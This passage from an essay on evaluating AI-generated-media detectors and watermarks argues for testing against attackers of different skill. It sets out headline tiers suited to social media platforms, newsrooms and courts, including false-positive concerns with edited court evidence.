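An evaluator can consider more than one kind of attacker. Microsoft's report separates them by skill. Young and colleagues think watermarks and fingerprints can help investigators recover a lost manifest when the attacker is a hobbyist. They expect advanced attackers, such as those working for a state, to defeat even the best manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They also say that novices can easily remove visible labels, while removing the most robust invisible watermarks takes a sophisticated attacker.

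These are expert judgements rather than test results, but they show why tiers are useful. A watermark that fails against a state may still be worth adding if it stops most other people from removing it. Evaluators would have to test against both states and hobbyists to see the failure and the benefit.

The main objection is that vendors and journalists will quote the results from the easiest tier. This already happens. Aware's announcement was about a single class of attacks, and the DTS-Det abstract left out the lowest result.

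Reporting only the worst case would prevent this but leave operators with no figure for planning ordinary work. It makes more sense to choose the headline tier before the test, based on how people will use the tool, and to publish the lowest result next to the headline result. A certification body can require vendors that use its mark to quote both figures. Nobody can impose that on a research paper or a press release, so the objection still partly applies to them.

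### Three uses

The right headline tier depends on what the attacker can learn and on the harm a wrong answer would do. These are typical conditions for three users:

| | Social media platform | Newsroom | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to check | Millions | A few, often poor copies | One or a few, sometimes with the original |
| Attacker's attempts | Many, through several accounts | Usually one | Usually one, after long preparation |
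| What the attacker can learn | Whether the platform added a label | Little, unless the newsroom uses a public tool | Possibly the tool and how it works |

A platform should give most weight to casual users and to people who follow a ready-made method and can see whether a label appears. These two groups probably account for most deliberate evasion, and a single missed fake is rarely a disaster. The false positive rate has to be very low, because most uploads are genuine. The platform should still test the surrogate tier, since one skilled person can share a working method with thousands.

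Platforms that display provenance data should also test against a casual attacker who changes the date in a photograph's metadata. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Young and colleagues warn that this could lead platforms to display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit.

A newsroom faces fewer fakes, but someone who wants to plant a major false story may have weeks to prepare and the backing of a government. If the newsroom uses a private tool, that person can't see its results and has to work with surrogates. The main test should therefore use attacks prepared on surrogates, include copies that have been compressed or re-recorded, and cover the languages and kinds of scene the newsroom deals with. Wojciak and anlen point out that many detectors look for faces, which makes them ineffective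 on footage of explosions or fires.

Journalists can also wait, call witnesses or decide not to publish, so an uncertain result does them less harm than a wrong one. In the Sudanese case, anlen writes that no answer was better than a bad one. A newsroom should ask how often the tool gives a confident wrong answer under attack, and count uncertain results separately.

A court needs the most demanding test. A party to a case may have a strong motive, months to prepare and the money to hire an expert. In many courts, each side can also examine the other's technical evidence, so the detector's methods may not stay secret. The evaluator should test the detector against attackers with full access to it, including both those who want a fake accepted and those who want real footage thrown out. If the detector fails this test, its score shouldn't decide a case without other evidence, such as the original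 file and a record of who has handled it.

False positives can cause trouble in court even without an attacker. Wojciak and anlen describe a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia. An analysis flagged it as AI because parts were blurred and someone had drawn a red circle around a key area. The specialists explained that these were ordinary edits, not an attempt to deceive. Lawyers often mark up footage like this, so a detector meant for court use also needs its false positive rate measured on genuine videos with such edits.
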